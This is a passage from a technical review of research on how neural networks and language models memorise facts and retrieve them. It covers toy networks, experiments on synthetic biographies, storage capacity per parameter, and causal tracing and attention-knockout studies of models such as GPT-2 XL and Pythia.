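The numbers for a valid name cancel out, while any mismatch activates one of the two neurons. The researchers had not expected this solution, and built a second network by hand that uses only this method. Its two neurons can handle a list of any length without superposition if the weights are precise enough to keep the numbers distinct and no first or last name occurs twice. If the list contained Michael Jordan, Michael Phelps and Barbara Jordan, the network would also treat "Barbara Phelps" as valid, because its numbers would cancel out too.

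Training can find the two-neuron solution too, but reliably only from suitable starting weights or with help, such as noise from training on small batches. The solution is fairly stable. Randomly changing the weights by about 10% lowered accuracy, but further training restored it.

The two mechanisms leave different information for later layers. In the first network, the pattern of active neurons shows which athlete the name belongs to. In the second, all valid names give the same output, so a later layer could not use it to find the athlete's sport. The first mechanism may be more relevant to language models, which need to keep a person's identity to recall facts about them. The researchers suspect that trained networks also use this mechanism in pure form, but have not found an example.

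### Storing examples or storing features

In the tasks so far, the network has only facts to memorise. In an older experiment from the AI company Anthropic, a network could either memorise its training examples or learn features that apply to new ones. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) used almost the same tiny network as Elhage and colleagues had in their work on superposition, but limited the number of training examples.

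Each example is a list of 10,000 features, of which about ten are active at a time. The network compresses the list, x, into two numbers and then tries to reconstruct it:

reconstruction = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here W is a matrix with two rows, and b is a vector of biases. Two dimensions are far too few for all the features, so the network can reconstruct only some of the data well.

With few training examples, the vectors for the features looked scattered, but the vectors for the examples were spaced evenly around a circle, so ten examples would be 36 degrees apart. The network represented each whole example as if it were one feature, with its own direction. With many examples, the example vectors looked scattered and the feature vectors were orderly. Five features formed a regular pentagon, and the network mostly did not represent the other 9,995.

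To follow the change, Henighan and colleagues measured how much of the available space each example takes up. If hᵢ is the vector for example i, and ĥᵢ is the same vector scaled to length 1, the measure is

dimensionality of example i = |hᵢ|² ÷ (sum over all examples j of (ĥᵢ · hⱼ)²)

An example whose vector is at right angles to all the others has a dimensionality of 1. Ten examples spaced evenly in two dimensions share them equally, so each has a dimensionality of 0.2. The same formula applies to features. As the dataset grew, the dimensionality of the examples fell and that of the features eventually rose.

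Between roughly 700 and 5,000 examples, the network stored neither the individual training examples nor the general features cleanly, and its error on new data got worse before it improved, a pattern known as double descent. Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, repeated the experiment and saw the same three stages, but the boundaries were at about 100 and 20,000 examples. Neither he nor Henighan and colleagues could explain the difference. Marius Hobbhahn, in *More Findings on Memorization and Double Descent*, also reproduced the main pattern, using a tenth as many features.

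Jermyn then looked for what triggers the change. Networks began to learn general features once each feature had appeared in the training data about ten times, regardless of how many examples that took. The pattern was less clear in networks with more than two dimensions. Changing the penalty on large weights made no difference, although a stronger penalty should have made the networks switch to features sooner if the trigger were running out of room for examples.

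### A memorised example beside general features

Jermyn's second extension comes closest to the situation in a language model, where some passages and facts recur many times amid general patterns. He trained the network on 30,000 examples, enough for it to learn general features, but included one example five times. The network stored this example alongside four general features, instead of the five it would otherwise have learned. When more than five different examples were repeated, the network stored five of them and none of the general features.

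This is the clearest small example of a network representing a memorised item alongside general features. Both are directions in the same two-dimensional space, where they compete for room. Unlike in gradient starvation, plenty of error remains to learn from, but the space cannot fit another direction.

A rough calculation explains which of the two wins. Suppose that each of N features is active in a fraction p of the T training examples. Learning one feature then helps on p × T occasions. A single example contains about p × N active features, so memorising an example that appears R times helps on R × p × N occasions. Memorisation is worth more if

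R > T ÷ N

The frequency p cancels out of the threshold. With T = 30,000 examples and N = 10,000 features, the threshold is three appearances, although the argument leaves out a constant factor. In Jermyn's experiments, the boundary was near 0.4 × T ÷ N when T was large relative to N. When T was smaller, the network needed more repetitions than the formula predicts. Some networks near the boundary memorised the example for a while and then lost it.

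The experiment also raises the question of whether a repeated example differs in kind from a feature. In a discussion of the paper, one reader argued that a Bible verse quoted in many documents is a property of the text, just like a common word pair. Another pointed out that when there are fewer examples than features, treating each example as a feature is the simpler explanation of the data. Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, replied that only the network that learns the true features does better than chance on new data. But that test works because the researchers know which features generated the data. In ordinary text, a memorised passage may be a very specific feature, and the two may differ only in degree.

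Olah also looked for memorised examples in a network with 512 hidden neurons, trained to recognise handwritten digits. He used a version of dimensionality measured along the direction in which each example stands out most. Most digits had similar values, but a few had values almost 100 times higher, and these tended to look strange. The network may have memorised them as special cases. Olah described the result as far from conclusive, since unusual digits might stand out without being memorised.

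### What random inputs leave out

Memorisation is easy to count with random inputs because they lack most of the complications of real text. The subject is usually a single token, whereas many real names have several. No other words surround the fact, and no common phrase favours the same answer. Jermyn's experiment includes general features alongside a memorised example, but the network reconstructs its input instead of predicting the next token, and he did not measure how much the example and the features each contribute to one output. These experiments therefore show that memorised examples and general features can share a space, but not how they combine when they favour the same word.

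Basareh and colleagues made the facts slightly less random. In one dataset, all relations were symmetric, like "sibling of", so half of the facts followed from the other half. In another, one of three relations combined the other two, as "grandmother of" combines "mother of" and "parent of". With 360 or more facts, models needed fewer dimensions for these datasets than for random facts, so they must have used the rules to some extent.

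However, this advantage appeared only after an extensive search over training settings, including the learning-rate schedule and the penalty on large weights. When the researchers tuned only the learning rate and batch size, models needed as many dimensions for the structured facts as for the random ones. A model therefore may not use a rule in the data to save space, even when training can find weights that do.

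## Experiments on small language models trained on synthetic biographies

To make synthetic biographies, a program invents people, gives them random attributes and describes them in ordinary English sentences. The researcher controls the facts, and so knows every fact in the training data, how often it appeared during training and in what words. Random pairs of tokens allow the same control but lack the longer names and varied wording of biographies.

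Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, introduced the dataset that the later experiments build on. One invented person, Anya Briar Forger, comes from Princeton, studied communications at MIT and works for Meta. Zucchet and colleagues adapted the dataset in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) to follow learning step by step. In their version, each person has a unique three-part name and six attributes: date of birth, birthplace, university, major, company and current city. Each attribute has 25 sentence templates, and for each person the researchers set five aside for testing, so a model cannot pass the test by repeating a training sentence. The name and the type of attribute always come before the answer, so a model that has learned the fact can predict the answer from the preceding text.

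In the standard run, the model was an eight-layer transformer with 44 million parameters, trained on biographies of 64,000 people. Training took 16,000 steps with 128 biographies per step, so each person appeared about 32 times, each time in a newly assembled biography.

### General statistics first, then a plateau, then the facts

In a short first phase, the model learned only how common each answer is. If 100 majors are equally common, the best prediction without knowledge of individuals gives each major a probability of 1%. Zucchet and colleagues calculated the loss that such predictions would give, and their model's loss fell to that level and plateaued. The model began to learn which person had studied which major only after this plateau.

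The loss on the plateau reflects a predictive feature that the model learns before the fact. The phrase "holds a degree in" makes majors likely, just as "in the country of" makes country names likely. If every major were a single token in the vocabulary of 32,000, this phrase would raise the probability of the right one from 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 100, and any further increase would have to come from the fact. The experiment shows which the model learns first, but the researchers did not measure how much each contributes to the final answer.

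The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people, in populations from 4,000 to 256,000. The paper shows this in a graph but gives no formula. Doubling the population halves how often each person appears, so the result implies that the model needs roughly the same number of biographies per person to leave the plateau, regardless of population size. This makes sense statistically, because a single biography is not enough to establish that a major belongs to a particular person. The same phases appeared with other learning rates and batch sizes, in models with up to 400 million parameters, and in a model that uses recurrence instead of attention.

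### Transplanting attention patterns

Seeing several biographies of the same person helps the model only if it connects the answer with the name. The prediction error has little effect on how the model processes the name until attention carries information from the name to the position of the answer. Zucchet and colleagues therefore suspected that the model spends the plateau learning where to attend.

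They tested this by training a reference model and saving checkpoints. They then trained a new model from the same initial weights, but replaced its attention patterns at every layer with those that a reference checkpoint computed for the same text. The rest of the new model learned as usual. With attention patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. Patterns from earlier checkpoints helped less, and most of the improvement came from changes in the patterns during the plateau.

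Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model. By then, the model had shifted some attention from the name to the words that reveal the type of attribute. Learning the general feature first therefore seems to delay learning the fact, even though much prediction error remains. Zhao and Du found a similar delay when symbols drew attention away from variable names.

The transplant is good evidence that attention limits learning during the plateau. There is weaker evidence that the crucial change is attention to names, because that claim rests on a correlation, and an attention weight does not show what information a head copies. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) also attributes sudden gains in language models to newly learned attention patterns. It found that larger models learn these patterns faster and more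 reliably, whereas the length of the plateau in the biography experiments depended more on the data than on model size.

### Common and rare people

If attention learns to read names from a few people who appear often in the training data, it can then read the names of others. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by making the probability of drawing the i-th person proportional to i^(−α). An α of 0 makes everyone equally common, and an α of 1 gives Zipf's law. The plateau was shortest when α was between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the population size.

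With 64,000 people and α = 0.7, the most common person would appear in about 23,000 of the two million biographies and the rarest in about 10. If all people were equally common, each would appear in 32. Uneven frequencies therefore shorten the plateau but slow the learning of rare facts afterwards. The best α was higher when training was shorter or the population was larger, because the plateau then takes up more of the run.

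A warm-up, in which the model trains first on a small group and then on everyone equally, avoids much of this trade-off. In a population of 128,000, a model trained this way recalled 94.9% of the attributes. To check that the first model had not simply benefited from having fewer people to learn, the researchers trained another on only 83,000 people. It recalled 97.7% of their attributes, or 63.3% of the attributes in the full population.

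### Unfamiliar people and new facts

Soon after the plateau, the model began to hallucinate about people who were not in the training data. The best prediction for these people is still 1% for each major, but the model gave particular wrong answers higher probabilities, and its loss rose above that of a model with no information about individuals. It was less confident about these people than about those in the training data, so low confidence could help identify some of the errors.

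The model therefore responds to an unfamiliar name as if it had stored information about the person. An associative memory would do the same, because the vector for a new name overlaps with the vectors of stored names and partly retrieves their attributes. Zucchet and colleagues mention a similar explanation but do not test it.

They also continued training the finished model on new people only. Within a few hundred steps, it lost much of its stored information about the original people while learning little about the new ones. Mixing in biographies of the original people reduced the lasting damage but did not prevent the initial drop. Attention patterns hardly changed, so the damage is probably in the MLP layers. A small MLP without attention behaved the same way when it was trained on new pairs after storing 8,192 random ones. By contrast, further training on rare people already in the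 training data raised accuracy on them from about 50% to nearly 70%, with no such collapse.

Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, analysed forgetting in a one-layer transformer. Their theory predicts that a penalty on changing important weights slows forgetting without changing how much is eventually forgotten, whereas repeating old facts does change that amount. Experiments using biographies of 100,000 people for the old facts and 20,000 for the new were consistent with this. If the old data are no longer available, the model can generate a substitute. Wang and colleagues prompted the model with passages that had received high attention and used the text it produced for half the training mixture. This kept accuracy on the first token of old facts at 56%, compared with 21% for an earlier way of generating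 the text.

### Memorising a biography without learning about the person

A model can also store a fact in a form it cannot use. Allen-Zhu and Li showed this in 2023 by pretraining a model on biographies of 100,000 people and then fine-tuning it on questions about half of them. They then tested it on questions about the other half.

| Biographies in pretraining | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One per person, sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
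| Five wordings, fixed order | 41% |
| One wording, five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in random order | 96.6% |

When trained on one biography per person, the model correctly predicted the first token of more than 99% of the attributes in the biographies. It had memorised the text but could not answer questions about it. Neither increasing the model's size to 682 million parameters nor training for 1,350 passes over the data fixed this.

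In a fixed text, Anya's date of birth, home town and university always come before her employer, and together they predict "Meta" as well as her name does. To find out which clue the model used, Allen-Zhu and Li trained linear classifiers to read each attribute from the model's last layer at several points in the biography. With one fixed biography per person, the classifier for the employer was at most 2.4% accurate until the position directly before the employer, where it was 99.5% accurate. With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, it was almost perfect before any attribute had appeared. Shuffling makes the preceding attributes an unreliable clue, so the model has to associate the employer with the name.

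Wang and colleagues offer an explanation for the effect of rewording. In their one-layer model, attention concentrates on words that appear with few different answers. With more biographies per person, each template appears with more answers, so attention shifts from the template to the name. Their experiments with Pythia-160M fit this account. Whether trained on one or five biographies per person, the model correctly predicted the first token of over 95% of attributes in the training text. In new wordings, its accuracy was 15% with one biography and 95% with five, and the model trained on five attended more to names. This support is indirect, however, because the researchers averaged attention over all layers and did not test the effect of changing it.

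Models can also learn to answer questions about memorised facts without varied biographies. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave a model one fixed biography per person but included the questions about half the people in pretraining, it correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half. The pretraining questions might have changed how the model stored the facts, or taught it how to retrieve them.

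### Learning to retrieve before learning the fact

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, separated these possibilities by training on the two in turn. They used pretrained models and invented countries with invented capitals. In the first stage, one copy of Pythia-410M saw 1,000 capitals only in statements such as "The capital of A is B", and another copy saw them in five forms, including questions and commands. In the second stage, both copies had identical training on 1,000 new capitals, all in statements. The researchers then asked for the new capitals in several ways:

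| Request | First stage with statements only | First stage with five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |

Both copies had learned the new capitals equally well by every measure that used the original wording. Quadrupling the second stage left accuracy on the list form, "- Capital of X:", at 0.0% in the copy trained on statements. The other copy's gain from the first stage depended little on the facts. A first stage with the wrong capitals still raised accuracy on the list form to 64%, and one with currencies raised it to 90%.

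The difference arises at the last position of the request, where the model predicts the answer. In the copy trained only on statements, the researchers replaced the internal vector at that position in a list request with the one from "The capital of X is", which raised accuracy from 0.0 to 96.3%. The reverse swap lowered accuracy on statements from 99.7 to 2.3%. A vector from a question about another country's currency worked almost as well, so the vector cannot have supplied the answer. Adding the difference between the vectors for prompts ending in "is" and prompts ending in a colon raised accuracy to 92.1%.

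After a colon, the right capital usually failed to rank first even when the researchers compared it only with other capitals. The colon therefore seems to keep most of the stored fact from reaching the output, rather than merely favouring a common word over the capital. This complicates the idea that each reason for an answer simply adds to its logit.

Jang and colleagues also shifted the vector while the model was learning the new capitals, moving it towards the vectors produced by other request forms, but did not shift it during the test. Accuracy on "The capital of X:", a form they had not used to calculate the shift, rose from 2.4% to 94.3%. With a random shift, it was 10.0%. The model's state when it learns a fact therefore affects how it can later retrieve that fact.

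These failures differ from the earlier ones with fixed biographies. A sentence about a capital contains no other attributes that could replace the country as a clue, and the model could retrieve the capital when the request had a suitable ending. The results also depend on how well a model already handles a form. Qwen2.5-1.5B, another pretrained model, got 60% right on the list form without any training on it. The experiments do not show whether models trained from scratch on biographies would behave the same way.

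### Why a few examples can be enough

A small number of examples can teach a model to use many stored facts. When Jang and colleagues wrote 50 of the 1,000 new capitals in the five forms, accuracy on the list form rose from 0.0% to 38% for capitals that appeared only in statements. With 200 capitals in the five forms, it rose to 74%.

Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, prove a result of this kind for a related task. Given "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England, Marie Curie → ?", the model has to output the relation (nationality) and then the answer (Poland), which it has to retrieve because the prompt does not contain it. The MLP in their one-layer transformer already stores every fact, and fine-tuning changes only the attention.

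If attention weights all the words in the examples equally, the MLP receives their sum, which does not show who goes with which country. The model then cannot distinguish the right relation from one that would pair Einstein with England and Newton with Germany. Let v₁ to v₄ be the attention weights on Einstein, Germany, Newton and England. The right relation's logit exceeds that of the swapped one by an amount proportional to

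(v₁ − v₃) × (v₂ − v₄)

This is zero when the four weights are equal, but 0.09 when they are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, and the right relation then scores highest. Fine-tuning produces weights like the second set, roughly equal within each pair but different between pairs.

Huang and colleagues proved that the number of prompts needed for 99% accuracy grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of subjects. In their experiments, eight prompts were often enough for the model to learn the harder step of finding the relation. Most facts don't need to appear in fine-tuning, because the model learns a procedure that works for all of them.

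The proof assumes token vectors that do not overlap, an MLP built by hand, and training that supplies the relation as an intermediate step. Without that step, the researchers' partly trained model could not exceed one-third accuracy. The same attention pattern appeared when they pretrained the MLP instead of building it by hand.

### How many bits fit in a parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, used synthetic biographies to measure how much a model can store, and estimated about 2 bits per parameter. Their formula for biographies subtracts what the model still does not know from what there is to know:

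bits per person = (log₂ of possible names − loss on the name) + (log₂ of possible attributes − loss on the attributes)

Losses here are in bits. Each person's attributes contain 47.6 bits of information. With 160 million possible names and 100,000 people, knowing which names exist adds 10.6 bits per person. The whole dataset therefore contains about 5.8 million bits, which would fit in a model with 2.9 million parameters at 2 bits per parameter.

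Peak capacity was at least 2 bits per parameter for models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters, and no model exceeded 2.3. Reaching 2 bits took about 1,000 exposures to each fact, while 100 exposures gave about 1 bit. With 1,000 exposures, models without any MLP layers also came close to 2 bits, so attention layers can store facts too. With 100 exposures, removing the MLP layers cut capacity by a factor of more than 1.5. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits had almost no effect, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

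Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, obtained about 3.6 bits per parameter with random strings. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Their measure is

bits memorised = bits in the data − bits needed to encode the data with the model's predictions

A model's capacity is the largest number of bits it memorises from a dataset of any size. A model with 6.9 million parameters memorised about 25 million bits, the amount of information in 36,000 strings. Across model shapes, capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights.

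The figure of 2 bits counts only information about names and attributes, whereas the figure of 3.6 bits measures verbatim memorisation of text that contains no facts, counting every token of a string that the model continues from its exact beginning. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of language models from the facts they know, describes the higher figure as a refinement of the lower one, but it does not show that models can store 3.6 bits of facts per parameter.

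Different definitions do not fully explain the gap. Allen-Zhu and Li also found about 2 bits per parameter with one fixed biography per person, so flexible retrieval is not the cause. Basareh and colleagues also found about 2 bits with no sentences in the training data, which rules out the capacity used to learn English. The amount of training may matter. Morris and colleagues trained on two billion strings, counting repeats, so a model would have seen each string in a dataset of 100,000 about 20,000 times. Neither paper isolates the cause, and even similar measurements can disagree. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the method of Morris and colleagues with another family of small transformers and found only 0.78 bits per parameter.

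Ordinary text also contains general patterns that a model can learn. When Morris and colleagues trained models on web text, the models memorised individual passages until the data exceeded the models' capacity. With more data, memorisation of each passage fell and predictions for new text improved. Henighan and colleagues found a similar change in small networks, from storing examples to storing features.

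Training on other text can also reduce a model's capacity for facts. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies with seven times as much junk, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 for facts seen 100 times, but only 1.3 for facts seen 1,000 times. When they put the same special token in front of every useful text, the capacity for facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 2 instead of 20, even though nothing in the training data explained the token.

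## Tracing how pretrained models retrieve a fact

A pretrained language model learns its facts from ordinary text, so researchers cannot choose the facts or control how often the model sees them. But they can change something inside the model while it processes a prompt and check whether the answer changes.

A competent model completes "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German". According to the standard account, it does this in three stages. First, attention heads in the early layers combine the parts of the name at its last token. Information flows only from left to right, so this is the first position where the whole name is available. Second, MLP layers at that position add attributes of the person to the residual stream. These might include her language, Germany, politics and physics. Third, attention heads in later layers move the requested attribute to the end of the prompt.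 The vector at "is" already contains information about the relation, which guides what the heads extract.

*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) describes largely the same account as canonical. That account developed over several years, as researchers moved from describing what neurons respond to towards testing what an answer depends on.

### MLP neurons as keys and values

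The second stage treats MLP layers as lookup tables. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) used "key" for the pattern that activates a neuron and "value" for the vector the neuron outputs in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They examined both in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text.

Researchers collected the 25 passages that most strongly activated each of 160 randomly chosen neurons. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron. In the lower layers, most patterns were superficial, such as passages ending in the word "substitutes". In the upper layers, more of them concerned meaning, such as passages about television shows.

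The researchers multiplied the values by the unembedding matrix to get a ranking of words for each neuron. For up to 3.5% of neurons in the upper layers, the top-ranked word was the one that followed the passage that activated the neuron most. Random guessing would match only 0.0004% of the time. The lower layers had almost no such matches.

Single neurons rarely determined a layer's output. A typical passage activated between 10 and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual neuron. So we shouldn't expect to find one neuron that stores Merkel's mother tongue. To learn whether a particular answer depends on the neurons, we would also have to intervene on them rather than only observe them.

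### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing for this purpose. It is a form of activation patching, which means replacing an internal vector in one run with the vector from another run. For the prompt about Merkel, it would take three runs:

1. The model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save all its internal vectors.
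2. They add random noise to the embeddings of "Angela Merkel", which makes "German" less likely.
3. They repeat the noisy run but restore one saved vector, at one position and layer, and let the model continue from there.

The importance of the restored vector is its indirect effect:

indirect effect = probability of "German" in run 3 − probability of "German" in run 2

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector at the subject's last token, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

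A restored vector could already contain the answer, or later layers could need it to find the answer. To distinguish these possibilities, Meng and colleagues restored a vector but held the MLP outputs at the same token at their noisy values. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of it. Holding the attention outputs fixed made no comparable difference. The MLP layers in between must therefore process the name in a way that the answer depends on.

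Meng and colleagues proposed that each middle MLP layer recalls some properties of the subject, and that attention later copies their sum to the end of the prompt. They tested this with ROME, which treats an MLP's output matrix W as an associative memory and adds one outer product to it. If k is the pattern of neuron activations for the subject and v is an output that produces the new answer, the edited matrix is

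W + (v − Wk) × (C⁻¹k)ᵀ ÷ (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Multiplying this by k gives exactly v. The matrix C, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia text, describes how activation patterns usually vary and helps limit the edit's effect on other facts. On a standard editing test, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. But ordinary fine-tuning of one layer achieved 99.6%, so a successful edit is weak evidence about where the model had stored the old fact.

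### Attention knockout

Causal tracing shows which vectors carry useful information, but not when that information reaches the end of the prompt. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) investigates this by selectively blocking attention, the only mechanism that moves information between positions. The method, called attention knockout, sets the attention scores between two positions to minus infinity, which makes the attention weights zero. It blocks several neighbouring layers at once, because information might otherwise get through just before or after a single blocked layer.

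In the middle and upper layers of GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, blocking the last position's attention to the subject cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words cut the probability by 35 to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the last position before information about the subject does. The order was the same whether the prompt mentioned the subject or the relation first.

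To see what the subject's vector contains by the time attention uses it, the researchers multiplied it by the unembedding matrix and took the 50 highest-ranked tokens. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the later layers, nearly half of the tokens appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Removing the outputs of ten early MLP layers reduced this share by about 88%, while removing attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%.

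For 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2 XL, attention in at least one layer added to the last position a vector in which the final answer ranked first. In these cases, the answer's average rank in the subject's vector was about 1,000. Attention therefore selects one of the subject's many attributes instead of copying the most prominent one.

The third stage also uses some stored knowledge. Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights link a token of the subject's name directly to the answer in 30.2% of these cases, and in 39.3% for GPT-J. A fact can therefore be stored partly in the attention weights, even if MLP layers contribute most at the subject's position.

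### Newer models and facts that change

Earlier interventions were mostly on GPT models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) extended them to 17 models. GPT and Llama models relied on early MLP layers, as in the previous work. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, restoring early attention at the subject's last token had a larger effect than restoring early MLP layers. Choe and colleagues infer that these models store facts mainly in attention. However, early attention also combines the tokens of a name, and an MLP layer needs the combined name to look up facts about, say, Angela Merkel. Restoring early attention could therefore have a large effect even if the facts are stored in MLP layers.

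Some facts also depend on a time, as well as a subject and a relation. Cristiano Ronaldo, for example, played for Real Madrid in 2010 and for Juventus in 2020. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) studies how four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters use the year in prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". Attention knockout showed that information about the year moves to the subject's position in the early to middle layers, and directly to the last position from the middle layers onwards.

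They then replaced the subject's vector in a prompt about one year with its vector from a prompt about another. This raised the logit of the second year's answer and lowered that of the first year's, while the logits of answers for other years hardly changed. A general adjustment for the year, estimated from other subjects, reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect. Earlier words can therefore influence which attributes the subject's vector favours, so the vector is more than a fixed list of attributes. In the prompt about Merkel, "mother tongue" comes before the name and could influence her vector in a similar way.

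### The circuit for athletes' sports

Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied in more detail how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. They used 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%. Each prompt began with an example about golf, to get the model to answer with a sport without favouring any of the three.

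The team worked backwards from the answer. They replaced each component's output at the last position with its output for an athlete in a different sport, and let the replacement affect only the final logits. Few components mattered, and the most important was attention head 20 in layer 16. Using a linear formula built from this head's weights and the unembedding, the team could read the sport from the vector at the end of the athlete's name. Replacing the model from layer 16 onwards with this formula reduced accuracy only from 100% to 98%.

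The same formula was already about 90% accurate at layer 6, so the model had computed the sport well before that head read it. The formula also worked nearly as well when the input was only the athlete's name, with no question or example. Context therefore made little difference here, unlike in the questions about Ronaldo, where the year mattered.

Removing attention from layer 2 onwards at the name's last token also did little harm. This let the team divide the process into three parts:

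| Part | Where it happens | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Combining tokens | Layers 0 and 1 | Brings the parts of the name together |
| Lookup | MLP layers 2 to 6 | Produces a vector from which the sport is readable |
| Extraction | Mainly head 20 in layer 16 | Turns that vector into logits for the sports |

With the simplified lookup and extraction, the circuit was still 85% accurate. For two-token names, the first part could be simplified further to the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the last name, which reduced accuracy modestly. Neither vector alone usually determines the sport, so the lookup has to respond to their combination.

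The selected athletes may include some whose sport the model guessed correctly by luck, although the 50% threshold should have limited their number. The circuit otherwise agrees well with the three-stage account, and it narrows the search for how the model looks up a sport to five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons.

### Why the lookup may have no readable steps

The team could not explain how those five layers turn a name into a sport. They ruled out one simple hypothesis, that the model combines the tokens into a representation of the athlete in a single step, but many similar hypotheses remained. In a later post, Google DeepMind's team argued that pure memorisation may have no intermediate steps that people could understand.

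Their argument distinguishes features that apply to only one example, such as being Michael Jordan, from features that many examples share, such as having the first name George. In pure memorisation, known examples do not help with new ones, so the shared features available before the lookup must be irrelevant to the answer.

The remaining possibility is that each neuron represents an arbitrary combination of individual athletes. A neuron might output 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge, for example. We could describe it completely by listing its output for every athlete, but the list would have no simpler meaning. The network would then be a sum of thousands of such lists, and describing it would explain no more than listing which sport each athlete plays.

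This argument is persuasive about what the intermediate steps mean, but it doesn't rule out a simple explanation of how they fit together. The small hand-written network, for example, gave each athlete a binary code whose digits mean nothing outside the code, yet we can easily follow how the network works. The team mention a comparable possibility for Pythia, in which each neuron weakly and independently predicts the sport and the network adds up the predictions.

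Facts about the same person can also help to predict one another. A model that has retrieved Merkel's nationality can make a good guess at her mother tongue, so "Germany" could be a readable intermediate step towards "German". The argument excludes features that depend on an earlier lookup, but such features could be common in a model that knows many related facts about each person.

### Which layers a fact needs

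In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) asked which layers must process the subject before the model can answer. They tested LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers) on 2,000 facts each.

The first step is to find the layer where processing of "Angela Merkel" can stop. An operation called locking copies the name's vectors from one layer into all later layers at the same positions, so that those layers can no longer change them. The path ends at the earliest layer from which the vectors can be locked with the model still answering "German", which is layer 9 in the paper's illustration.

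The next operation, isolating, tests which layers before that point are necessary. The researchers run a second prompt, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", whose answer is "English". They send Merkel's vectors through only a few chosen layers, passing the output of each chosen layer straight to the next. At all other layers up to the last chosen one, the model receives Gates's vectors. If it still answers "German", it did not need to process Merkel's name in the layers her vectors skipped.

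The search jumps as far ahead as it can. In the illustration, sending Merkel's embeddings straight to layer 5 makes the model answer "English", but if they are sent to layer 4, it still answers correctly. The search then jumps from layer 4 to layer 8. The result is a minimal path through the layers. A second search removes the limit on where the path may end, to test whether the model can also find the answer in later layers.

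| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average last layer of the first path | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Average steps in the first path, including the embedding | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| First paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different, alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average last layer of the alternative path | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| Average steps in the alternative path | 9.5 | 10.5 |

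Most facts therefore need several layers, but not an unbroken run of them, and most have at least two paths. The researchers also joined the start of a fact's first path to the end of its alternative path. At least one such combination worked for 35.4% of prompts in LLaMA and 32.8% in Qwen, so parts of the two paths are often interchangeable.

When later layers received the vector from the end of the first path but all earlier layers received Gates's vectors, LLaMA stopped giving the right answer in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56.1%. Other positions in the prompt apparently also depend on information from Merkel's vectors at intermediate stages, so attention may not read the answer from one finished vector alone.

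*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also found that layers work together, in a model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Any single early MLP layer had an indirect effect of at most about 0.03, but MLP layers 1 to 8 together had an effect of 0.781. Adding the attention output of layer 0 raised it to 0.943.

The search looks for the longest jumps that the model can tolerate, so the minimal paths do not show that a model normally skips layers. They also do not isolate stored knowledge from other cues. The words "mother tongue" already make a language a likely next word, and "Merkel" looks like a German surname, so a path might need to add only a little to make "German" the top prediction. This could be one reason LLaMA's first paths end so early.

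Hochman and colleagues repeated the search without the vectors from the second prompt to check whether those vectors had distorted it. The paths were almost the same length, but the alternative paths ended about three to four layers later on average. Hochman and colleagues leave open whether models use the alternative paths in normal operation. Their search tries only a few of the possible combinations, so there could be many more paths than they found.

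### Why editing works in the wrong place

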